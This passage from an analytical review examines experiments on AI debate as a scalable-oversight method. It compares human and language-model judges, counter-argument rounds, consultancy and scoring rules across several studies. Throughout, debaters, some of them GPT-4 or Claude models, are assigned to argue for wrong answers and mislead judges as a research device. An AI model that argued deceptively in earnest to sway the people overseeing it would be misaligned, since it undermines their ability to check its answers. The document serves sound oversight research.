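For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired new writers (ten according to the paper's main text, twelve according to its appendix). For each question, a writer saw both original arguments and rebutted one of them. Writers had to respond to that argument, not simply make a new case for the other answer, and could add more quotations. They again earned more for defending an incorrect answer (75 cents per judge, compared with 20 cents for a correct one).

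Since the pay depended only on the judges' choices, the writers had some reason to ignore the instructions and write a better version of the original argument for their side. Members of the research team checked for this by reading every argument and counter-argument on four randomly chosen stories. In their judgment, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. They also rated quality out of ten, based on whether they could think of something more convincing to say. Counter-arguments for correct answers averaged 7.9 and those for incorrect answers 7.1. The raters were not independent, but their figures make it unlikely that the result came from writers failing to address the opposing argument.

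Parrish and colleagues chose the judges more carefully than before. They hired 32 people through Upwork and gave them a pilot task. The judges answered before seeing the counter-arguments, again after seeing them, and a third time after up to five minutes with the story, which they had not seen until then. The 16 who did best on the third answer went on to the main experiment, where they had five minutes for each judgment, with the story available throughout. The researchers based this new limit on the pilot, in which three quarters of these 16 judges' answers took at most 101 seconds with the first arguments and at most 195 seconds with the story, or about five minutes in total.

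The judges answered each question twice. With arguments, a judge answered first after seeing both sides' arguments and quotations, then again after seeing the counter-arguments and any new quotations. Without arguments, the judge saw the quotations from each stage but none of the prose. This control addresses the problem in Maren's story, where the reply also showed the judge another sentence. Here, judges in both conditions saw the extra sentences and got a second look at the passage, but only those in the condition with arguments saw the replies.

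Judges answered on a seven-position slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Parrish and colleagues first used a payment scheme they call "simple", under which a judge who moved the slider all the way gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Some explained in a survey that they didn't like to appear indecisive, or thought they were supposed to pick whichever answer sounded better. The researchers therefore switched to a second scheme, under which a fully confident answer gained 45 cents if right and lost 55 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 20 cents. This raised the threshold for answering to 75%. They also reminded the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

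| Incentives | Materials | Judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct answers per incorrect one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Quotations only | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| Simple | Quotations only | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 4.3 |
| Simple | Quotations and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 |
| Simple | Quotations and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 3.5 |
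| Stronger | Quotations only | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 4.6 |
| Stronger | Quotations only | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Quotations and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 4.5 |
| Stronger | Quotations and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 4.9 |

The judges had more experience by the time the stronger incentives began, so a difference in results between the two payment schemes could reflect experience as well as payment. Comparisons within each scheme are safer.

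### The effect of the counter-arguments alone

In the last two rows of the table, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after readers saw counter-arguments. Those rows alone don't show that the counter-arguments helped, because the share also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%, among judgments made without any arguments, where the second stage added only more quotations and more time. The counter-arguments' contribution is the first increase minus the second. Parrish and colleagues don't report this difference, so it has to be calculated from their percentages.

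| Change in correct answers from first to second judgment | Simple incentives | Stronger incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With arguments and counter-arguments | −0.6 points | +4.1 points |
| With quotations only | 0.0 points | +3.4 points |
| Net effect of the counter-arguments | −0.6 points | +0.7 points |

The two net effects are tiny and point in opposite directions. The net effects on the share of incorrect answers are also tiny, at −0.1 points under the simple incentives and zero under the stronger ones. The improvement under the stronger incentives came entirely from judges who had abstained the first time and then answered. In both conditions, the share of correct answers rose by exactly as much as the share of abstentions fell. Excluding abstentions, the net effects on accuracy shrink to about 0.0 and +0.2 points.

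Parrish and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between conditions are larger than ordinary variation in the data would produce. The analysis covered three factors with two settings each: whether the judge saw arguments, whether it was the first or second judgment, and which incentives applied. With abstentions left out, none of the three had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. The combination of the first two matters most here because it corresponds to the difference of differences. If counter-arguments helped, accuracy would rise more from the first judgment to the second when judges saw arguments than when they didn't.

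On the full seven-point scale, only the incentives had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). Their effect was also significant when abstentions were counted as wrong answers. Both results mainly show that judges abstain more when abstaining pays better.

The paper also warns that arguments may do some harm. Under the simple incentives, judges who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. They gave 3.5 correct answers for every incorrect one by the second judgment, compared with 4.3 for judges who saw only quotations. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared under the stronger incentives. If the difference is real, it existed before judges read any counter-arguments, and the counter-arguments didn't change it.

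### Why the time limit is a weak explanation

Judges in both studies had little time, and some of the early judges in the single-turn study complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 90 and 120 seconds with this group. Accuracy hardly changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The little benefit that longer limits brought was clearest among judges who had only the story. If lack of reading time had made the arguments less useful, the judges with arguments should have gained the most.

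In the main single-turn experiment, most judges answered before the 90-second limit, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. The two-turn study set its limit based on how long people had spent in the pilot, which gave judges more than three times as long for each judgment, but the arguments still didn't help.

A separate experiment shows that people can make good use of help on such questions even when time is short. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) also used questions from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit. People working alone answered 48.6% correctly. When they could chat with an AI assistant that had access to the story, they answered 76.8% correctly, though the assistant scored 59.2% when asked the questions directly. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the assistant a question and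 then request a passage from the story that contained the answer.

This 28-point gain shows that readers with a five-minute limit have plenty of room to improve and can use outside help to do so. It doesn't show how much a debate should have helped. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, not 50%. The results come from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who had scored 89% without help. The assistant was often wrong, but it wasn't trying to defend a wrong answer, and it could respond to whatever the participant asked.

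Parrish and colleagues' judges would surely have done better with half an hour each, but only by reading the story, which would have made the debate unnecessary. The time limit explains why the judges needed help, but not why arguments and counter-arguments didn't provide it. Judging an argument about a whole story may require knowing most of the story, in which case two minutes and five minutes are both far too short. This version of the time explanation is harder to rule out, and Parrish and colleagues themselves allow that two minutes may not have been enough.

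### Other explanations

The second study had few judges. Only 13 of the 16 can have contributed to the analysis, because the 12 in F(1,12) is one less than the number of judges when every judge works in every condition. Under the simple incentives, leaving abstentions aside, judges with arguments were about three points less accurate than judges without them, and this difference wasn't significant. The study could therefore have missed a benefit of two or three points from counter-arguments. A benefit of ten points would be much harder to miss, and the percentages show no sign of one. The design may also have slightly understated the effect, because judges had to commit to an answer before they read the counter-arguments, and people are often slow to change their minds.

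The questions may have been a poor match for short exchanges. Parrish and colleagues read through the four stories and noticed two kinds of question. Some were settled by a fact in the story, so the writer with the wrong answer had to mislead or lie. Others were about something like a story's mood, where both answers had some truth in them and one was better. They suspected that the second kind made this set of questions especially hard to debate. A writer can't refute a claim about mood by quoting a sentence, because the evidence for it is spread over many pages. When Pang and colleagues asked readers how much of the text each question required, 26% of the responses for the hard half of QuALITY were at least a third of the text. Three quotations of 250 characters cover less than 3% of a typical story.

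The counter-arguments also lacked much of what makes a reply useful. Different people wrote the arguments and the counter-arguments, and the first writers did not know that anyone would answer them. Michael and colleagues think this weakened the debate from the start. Debaters who may face another round have a reason to avoid claims that their opponent can expose. The first writers in Parrish and colleagues' study lacked that reason, as did the second writers, who had the last word.

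So a judge might finish the debate with an unanswered accusation from each side, as in the exchange about the alien ship and the bounty hunters. Adding one counter-argument to each side therefore tests only a single reply, which a judge may find no easier to evaluate than the claim it attacks.

Michael and colleagues also point out that the judges couldn't ask questions. A judge who was unsure whether the story mentioned bounty hunters had to search for them. However, Khan and colleagues later found that human judges who only read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters after each round. This surprised them, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Their debates already had three rounds, so questions might help more in a shorter one. Still, there is little reason to think that letting the judges ask questions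 would have changed the result of the two-turn study.

The remaining explanation, the judges' access to the story, has the most support. Michael and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have helped judges little compared with skimming the story, so judges paid them little attention. Judges spent three seconds longer when they had arguments, which fits this suggestion well. The clickable quotations probably made the replies even less useful. A judge in either of these experiments could have clicked on Maren's line about the captain's watch and seen the sentence before it without waiting for a reply.

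Access to the story would also explain why quotations helped and prose didn't. A quotation shows a hurried reader where to look, and the reader can then often judge the meaning as well as the writer can. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider set of reading-comprehension studies. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of it comes from finding evidence rather than from checking claims more reliably. If so, the two New York University studies tested replies in a setting where judges could do much of what a reply does by themselves.

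Michael and colleagues, some of them from the same group, later hid the story from the judges and found that debate did better than consultancy. But they also let the debates run longer, allowed judges to ask questions, and recruited members of a university debating team. Their result makes the visible story a more likely cause of the earlier failure, but doesn't show that it was the only one.

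## Human judges who see only the debate

Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who therefore couldn't skim it. The judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Even a perfect judge would probably reach only about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

The ten-point gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after allowing for differences between judges (p = 0.049). The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the two formats had somewhat different participants.

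The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and judged another 163 sessions in which GPT-4 argued. The researchers used only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them.

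Each debate began with the judge stating a probability for each answer. After the simultaneous opening statements, the judge revised the probabilities, asked questions, and either ended the debate or asked for another round. In later rounds the debaters spoke in turn, but the judge saw their speeches only when both were finished. The debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the delay would have been a clue.

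One of the published debates is about the spy story *The Cool War*, in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer to why he does this is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The debater with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other debater quoted a report that the arrested Cubans claimed to have been "framed by a fat little Russian." The judge didn't see what this report had to do with the arms sale and put 70% on the wrong answer.

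In the second round, at the judge's request, the debater with the right answer showed that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, who gives his size as "short and fat" when someone asks about a hospital gown. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer and asked how the framing had worked. In the third round, the same debater quoted Pashkov leaving the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99%, remarking that the opponent hadn't contested any of this.

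A verdict after the opening statements would have been wrong. However, Michael and colleagues picked this transcript because it was interesting. Its later rounds also gave the judge new quotations and answers to direct questions, and the debaters did little to refute each other.

The judge's remark about the opponent's silence resembles the inference that Glazer and Rubinstein's listener draws when a debater has had a chance to reply and doesn't, taking the silence as a sign that there was no good reply. Michael and colleagues think this is why debaters needed less evidence than consultants. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%. A consultant has no opponent whose silence could support a claim, so the judge keeps asking for more text. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

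### The price of another round

Written as a formula, the judges' scoring rule is

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally places on the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stays at 50% and asks for no extra rounds scores −1. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, and 99% confidence in the wrong one scores −6.6. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their averages.

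In the Pashkov debate, two extra rounds took 0.10 off the judge's score but improved the rest of it from −1.74 to −0.01. The judge couldn't have known that in advance, because a judge deciding whether to continue doesn't know which answer is right and has to rely on expectations.

Take a judge who is 80% sure of one answer and whose confidence is well calibrated, meaning that such judgments turn out right 80% of the time. Stopping now scores log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 if the judge is right and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 if not. The average is

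0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) = −0.72.

The 0.72 is the entropy, in bits, of the judge's belief, which measures its remaining uncertainty. It would be 1 bit at 50% confidence and zero at complete certainty. Another round carries a penalty of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits, leaving less than 0.67 on average.

Another round is worthwhile if it is expected to remove at least 0.05 bits of the judge's uncertainty, which is a low bar. A judge who is 80% confident has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so a round that will either settle the question completely or change nothing needs only a 7% chance of settling it. A round that moves the judge more gradually has to move them further than one might expect. If it is equally likely to move the judge up to 90% or down to 70%, the remaining uncertainty will be 0.47 or 0.88 bits, which averages 0.675. That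 saves slightly less than 0.05 bits, so the judge should stop. If the swing is eleven points either way instead of ten, the judge should continue. Above about 99.4% confidence, no round can be worthwhile, because less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain.

Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round this low so that judges would keep going until they were very sure or had stopped learning anything. Judges often stopped too early anyway, and the paper suggests this was because the formula left out the time and effort of reading another round. Rounds could also be far apart. The judge of the Pashkov debate apologised for a misreading and blamed it on their state of mind "last week". In early pilots, the debaters agreed between themselves when to stop, with no input from the judge. Those debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the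 case already was.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Information per round | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

The information column compares the judge's final probability for the right answer with the initial one. Moving from 50% to 80% on the right answer gains 0.68 bits, while moving to 80% on the wrong answer loses 1.32. That is why judges of GPT-4's debates could be right 78% of the time and still gain nothing on average. A judge who goes from 50% to 99% gains about 1 bit if right and loses 5.6 if wrong, so one confident mistake cancels nearly six confident successes. Except in human debate, the average judge would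 have scored better by staying at 50%.

Judges of human debates gained an average of 0.09 bits per round, more than the 0.05-bit penalty for each round. This average doesn't show whether the later rounds were worth having, because the total gain over 2.7 rounds, about a quarter of a bit, could have come entirely from the opening statements. Judges stated new probabilities after every round, so the gain from each round could be calculated from the records, but Michael and colleagues report only the gain from start to finish.

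GPT-4's debates ran a round longer than the human ones, and judges learned almost nothing from them. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges also rated how well the debaters answered each other on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5. When the judge chooses when to stop, uninformative debates will tend to run long, because a judge who has learned little has a reason to ask for another round. These results therefore don't show that length made the debates worse.

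### Six mistakes after one round

Michael and colleagues tagged each mistaken verdict with one or more causes and described stopping too early as a central reason for judges' mistakes. The judge stopped after the opening statements in 25% of the mistaken debates, and in another 8% stopped immediately after switching to the other answer, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a total of 24 mistaken debates, which would make the counts six and two.

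This conclusion depends on how many correct verdicts also came after one round, which the paper doesn't report. If a quarter of the roughly 130 correct verdicts did, one-round verdicts were no more likely to be wrong than any others. The table shows how much difference this number makes.

| Correct verdicts after one round (assumed) | Error rate after one round | Error rate after two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
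| 13 of 130 (10%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 18 of 135 (13%) |
| 26 of 130 (20%) | 6 of 32 (19%) | 18 of 122 (15%) |
| 32 of 130 (25%) | 6 of 38 (16%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| 39 of 130 (30%) | 6 of 45 (13%) | 18 of 109 (17%) |

The last row's share of one-round debates is close to the highest possible. Debates lasted a mean of 2.7 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far below an average, no more than about 30% of them can have ended after one round. So one-round verdicts were at best slightly safer than later ones, and they may have been much riskier. Anyone can check which is true using the public debate data, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023).

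Even the exact count wouldn't show that stopping early causes mistakes. Judges presumably stop early when a question looks easy, so one-round debates should have fewer errors than the rest. If the error rates were equal, stopping early could still have caused some mistakes. The judges also differed in accuracy, and the two best were right in all 36 of their debates. If careful judges tend to ask for more rounds, longer debates would seem to improve accuracy more than they do.

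Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements, and again after any change of mind. An experimenter could apply this rule to a random half of the debates and compare the verdicts. One could also run a weaker test on the existing records by comparing the answer each judge favoured after the first round with their final answer.

Six of the 24 mistaken debates ended after one round, but three other faults were more common. In 11 debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in seven, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's. In five, the honest debater failed to respond to the opponent. At least five of the 11 debates with poorly used evidence went past one round, so the honest debater had another chance to find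 the right passage and missed it.

### Three rounds for every judge

Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds instead of letting judges decide when to stop, partly because of this finding about early stopping. They chose three because it was the fewest that let a debater criticise the opponent in the second round and defend against criticism in the third. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and for each speech the researchers sampled 16 versions and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive.

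The judges were 21 contractors, chosen from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Khan and colleagues didn't choose them by accuracy because someone overseeing an AI on questions without known answers couldn't do so. The main test used 47 QuALITY questions and produced 953 judgments.

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. These results, from different debaters and judges and a much larger sample, support Michael and colleagues' main finding. Judges who couldn't ask questions did just as well as those who could, so debate can evidently help people even when they can't influence it.

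The rise from 84% to 88% may not be due to the fixed number of rounds, which prevented anyone from stopping early, because the debaters, judges and questions had changed too. Judges also still made mistakes for reasons that a third round hadn't fixed. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, sometimes repeating old ones when the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater hadn't responded adequately to the opponent.

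Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the study, while still adjusting the design, and 16 replied. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said debates with more than three rounds would be useful. This is the most direct evidence from human judges that later rounds matter to them. It doesn't show that later rounds made them more accurate, because a judge who feels undecided after one round may already favour the right answer. Thirteen of the 16 also said they relied mostly on quotations, so the judges who wanted more rounds may have wanted to see more of the story.

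In another preliminary experiment, the researchers compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. They also changed the models and prompts several times. Human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across these changes, although it later fell with weaker debaters such as GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, but only with models as judges.

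### Judges with an opinion and no text

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on both studies, Julian Michael cautions that they used only one type of task, in which the judge didn't have access to a story and the debaters could provide verified excerpts from it.

Outside reading comprehension, tasks that people can't do alone but can judge with help are hard to find. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes a pilot in which five people judged debates and consultancies about what short programs would output. One program looks like a base converter but subtracts where it should divide, so converting 8 to base 3 gives 222 instead of 22. One judge reported working through a computation step by step without help, and a judge who can do that doesn't need a debate.

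*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions on little-known topics in science and technology, such as lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules. One question concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that a ban held back an existing market, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. In the debate, one side cites Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and insists that there was no such aircraft.

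Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They debated in three simultaneous rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. There was no hidden passage and no tool for checking quotations. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to judge by plausibility and their own memory. Each participant answered before the debate and again after all three rounds.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who had a consultancy instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below 50% because about half the participants held a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the false statements were written to fit those beliefs.

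That low starting point makes the rise harder to interpret. If the debate had confused people into guessing, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and the final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than that. The changes of mind are stronger evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. If people had been guessing, about 19 of those 38 would have switched. Consultancy moved people in both directions at about the same rate: 16 of 39 switched from wrong to right, and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. It also raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced.

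Carro and colleagues had two further groups read debates before discussing them with others. Before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all three groups, the number of people who were right rose from 157 of 324 (48.5%) before the debate to 190 (58.6%) afterwards, which is clearly better than guessing. This suggests that the benefit is closer to ten points than to the sixteen in the main condition.

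Final accuracy is about 30 points lower than in Khan and colleagues' study. The absence of verified quotations may explain much of the difference, since a reader who doesn't remember Concorde can't tell whether one debater invented it or the other is denying its existence. Another round doesn't help if both debaters just repeat their claims. The judges' experience may also contribute to the difference, since Carro and colleagues' participants were members of the public who judged one debate each, while Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice.

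Debate also beat consultancy, by 10% overall, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), where people with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about more familiar disputes, such as those over COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. By contrast, in Carro and colleagues' main condition, people who started with a false general belief gained more, rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. People probably hold their views on COVID-19 more firmly than their views on supersonic aircraft, which may be why the sceptics improved less.

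### What else changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all found that debate helped human judges, but none of them varied the number of rounds the judges read. Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study effectively did, by asking judges for an answer before and after the counter-arguments, and found no benefit. The later studies differed from Parrish and colleagues' 2022 debates in many other ways, so their success can't show that those debates failed for lack of extra rounds.

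| | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge could consult | The whole story, for five minutes | Quoted passages only | Quoted passages only | Nothing beyond the debate |
| Debaters | Freelance writers, with different people writing the rebuttals | Mostly trained debaters, the same ones throughout | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude Opus 4.5 |
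| Rounds | Two | Up to the judge, 2.7 on average | Three | Three |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | Yes | In one version | No |
| Judges | Freelancers chosen for accuracy | The debaters themselves, with feedback after each debate | Contractors chosen for agreement and explanations | Members of the public, one debate each |
| Compared with | The same quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no transcript | The judge's earlier answer, and consultancy |
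| Number of rounds varied for human judges? | Yes | No | No | No |

The comparison conditions also changed, which affects what counts as success. Parrish and colleagues tested whether prose helps a judge who already has the quotations, and none of the later human studies tested this. If judges who couldn't see the story had been given only the quotations from a three-round debate, they would surely have kept some of their improvement over guessing, and perhaps most of it.

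The improvement that Michael and colleagues attribute to longer debates has two possible sources. Judges may benefit from reading replies, but debaters may also write more honest opening statements when they know an opponent can answer them. To separate these effects, an experimenter could hold three-round debates and show some judges only the opening statements and others the full transcript. Both groups would read openings written under the threat of a reply, so any difference in accuracy would come from the later rounds. The experimenter could also hold debates that both sides know will end after one round, and compare those statements with the three-round openings to see whether the threat of a reply makes debaters more honest.

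## Language-model judges and debates of one to six rounds

A language model can judge thousands of debates for the price of a few human verdicts. Researchers have therefore used model judges to vary the number of rounds while keeping the task the same, which the later human studies did not do.

Khan and colleagues tested the widest range, from one round to six. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended assigned answers to 400 QuALITY questions, and a model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each speech, as it had for the human judges. The judges here were models that couldn't see the stories, and they did best after one or two rounds. As the debates grew longer, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held up, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The researchers attributed this to the weaker model's inability to deliberate over a longer exchange.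 They plot the accuracies with standard errors but don't print the values.

The judges had room to improve. In the main three-round experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was right in 76% of debates, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the answers, and 92.5% when it could read the story.

In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The judge asks the consultant a question in each round, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made it less inclined to agree with the consultant. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but accuracy is averaged over both, so it can still rise if the dishonest ones lose more. For example, if honest consultants' win rate falls from 90% to 85% and dishonest consultants' falls from 80% to 65%, the judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. A debate judge sees both sides from the start, so there is less misplaced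 trust for later rounds to reduce.

Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in the rest of their work. They wanted to leave room for criticism and defence, to prevent human judges from stopping too early, and to give the judge two chances to ask questions in the interactive version. None of these reasons depends on three rounds being more accurate than one, and they had evidence that three rounds were no more accurate for model judges.

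### Does the wrong side gain from later rounds?

Khan and colleagues infer from the lack of improvement that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. They suspect that the debater with the right answer chooses quotations badly, and that better choices would stop the decline.

Another of their results points the other way. The model that picked the best of the 16 drafts estimated how likely each was to persuade the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo was that model, its estimates fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Khan and colleagues conclude that convincing GPT-4-Turbo becomes harder for the wrong side as the rounds go on.

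Part of the conflict comes from comparing two different judges. Accuracy fell for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the estimates came from GPT-4-Turbo, and the wrong side could well gain with one model and lose with the other. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy stayed roughly flat, so replies didn't favour the truth as some might have expected them to, but the wrong side still won only about as often as before.

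GPT-4-Turbo's estimates may have improved when its verdicts didn't because it became surer of verdicts it would have reached anyway. Suppose it judges 100 debates and after one round gives the right answer a probability of 70% in 75 of them and 40% in the other 25. After three rounds, those probabilities are 90% and 30%. The average probability of the wrong answer has dropped from 37.5% to 25%, but the judge is right in 75 debates both times.

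The estimates also measure something different from a verdict. According to Kenton and colleagues, who built a different selection method in 2024, Khan and colleagues' method compared each draft with a dummy argument rather than the opponent's real one. So a draft for the right side could look stronger in round three even if the opponent's speech had improved just as much. The judge also reads only the draft picked as the best of 16. Drafts for the wrong answer varied much more in quality than drafts for the right one, so this selection helps the wrong side more. A typical wrong-side draft could get worse while the one that reached the judge stayed good.

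These explanations are compatible. Recording GPT-4-Turbo's probability for the right answer after every round of the finished debates would help separate them. If that probability rose while accuracy stayed flat, the judge was only becoming more confident.

A further experiment gives some support to the worry about quotations. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when it read only the quotations than when it also read the debaters' arguments, and it did worst with the arguments alone. The hurried human readers in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study had shown a weak version of the same pattern. A later round that repeats old quotations, as many of Khan and colleagues' did, therefore adds mainly argument, which helps the wrong side.

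### Questions that one round settles

Kenton and colleagues (2024) offer the simpler explanation that the judge can answer most QuALITY questions from the opening statements. If so, pointing out the opponent's mistakes brings no advantage on this task.

One of their debates shows how that can happen. The question, from BoolQ, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. In the first round, both debaters quote the article's explanation that the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. One argues that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. But the cystic duct is only one of the two ducts that form it, so the judge can see the mistake without a reply from the other debater.

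Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, including QuALITY and BoolQ, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Five had no hidden text and drew on school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge and graduate-level science. The last had questions about images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Cutting debates from three simultaneous rounds to one had no significant effect on judge accuracy, and neither did cutting consultancies from three rounds to one. The study therefore didn't reproduce the rise that Khan and colleagues found in consultancy.

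Debate did little for the judges on the tasks without hidden text, although these should have been a better test of replies because the debaters' advantage there lies in reasoning and knowledge. Only GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate after a three-round debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn because it was as capable as the debaters. Since debate helped these judges so little, two more rounds were unlikely to make a large difference.

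*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares debates of two and four turns on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The Claude models debated both with and without a calculator. The paper calls the units both "turns" and "rounds". If a turn is a single speech, the two-turn simultaneous debates contained no replies.

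Their measure, the agent score difference, is meant to capture how much a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth. It compares a situation in which the model argues for the true answer with one in which it argues for the false answer:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model is defending. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive number means that honesty pays. The advantage over judge accuracy is that this measure doesn't require a guess about how often a consultant would choose to lie.

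In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two situations produce the same transcript, so the agent score difference is just another way of scoring the judge. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors. This makes their results easier to read, because the measure in a simultaneous debate simplifies to 4p − 2, where p is the average probability that the judge assigns to the right answer.

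| Format | Two turns | Four turns | Judge's average probability for the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous debate | 1.383 | 1.423 | Rises from 84.6% to 85.6% |
| Sequential debate | 1.387 | 1.366 | Doesn't convert exactly |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 1.235 | 80.9% |

The extra turns raised the judge's accuracy by about one point in simultaneous debates and lowered it slightly in sequential ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give no margins of error and describe the effect as not significant.

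They also warn that the problems may be too simple, and suggest repeating the comparison on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems. In Irving and colleagues' theory, extra turns help only with questions in higher complexity classes. The objection is fair. The wrong answers in this experiment came from a language model instructed to make conceptual slips, such as reading "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more". The debater with the right answer can work through the problem correctly in an opening statement, and a judge who was already right 81% of the time without help needs little more. However, extra turns would help with a harder problem only if the dispute takes several steps to narrow down.

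### Do the replies refute anything?

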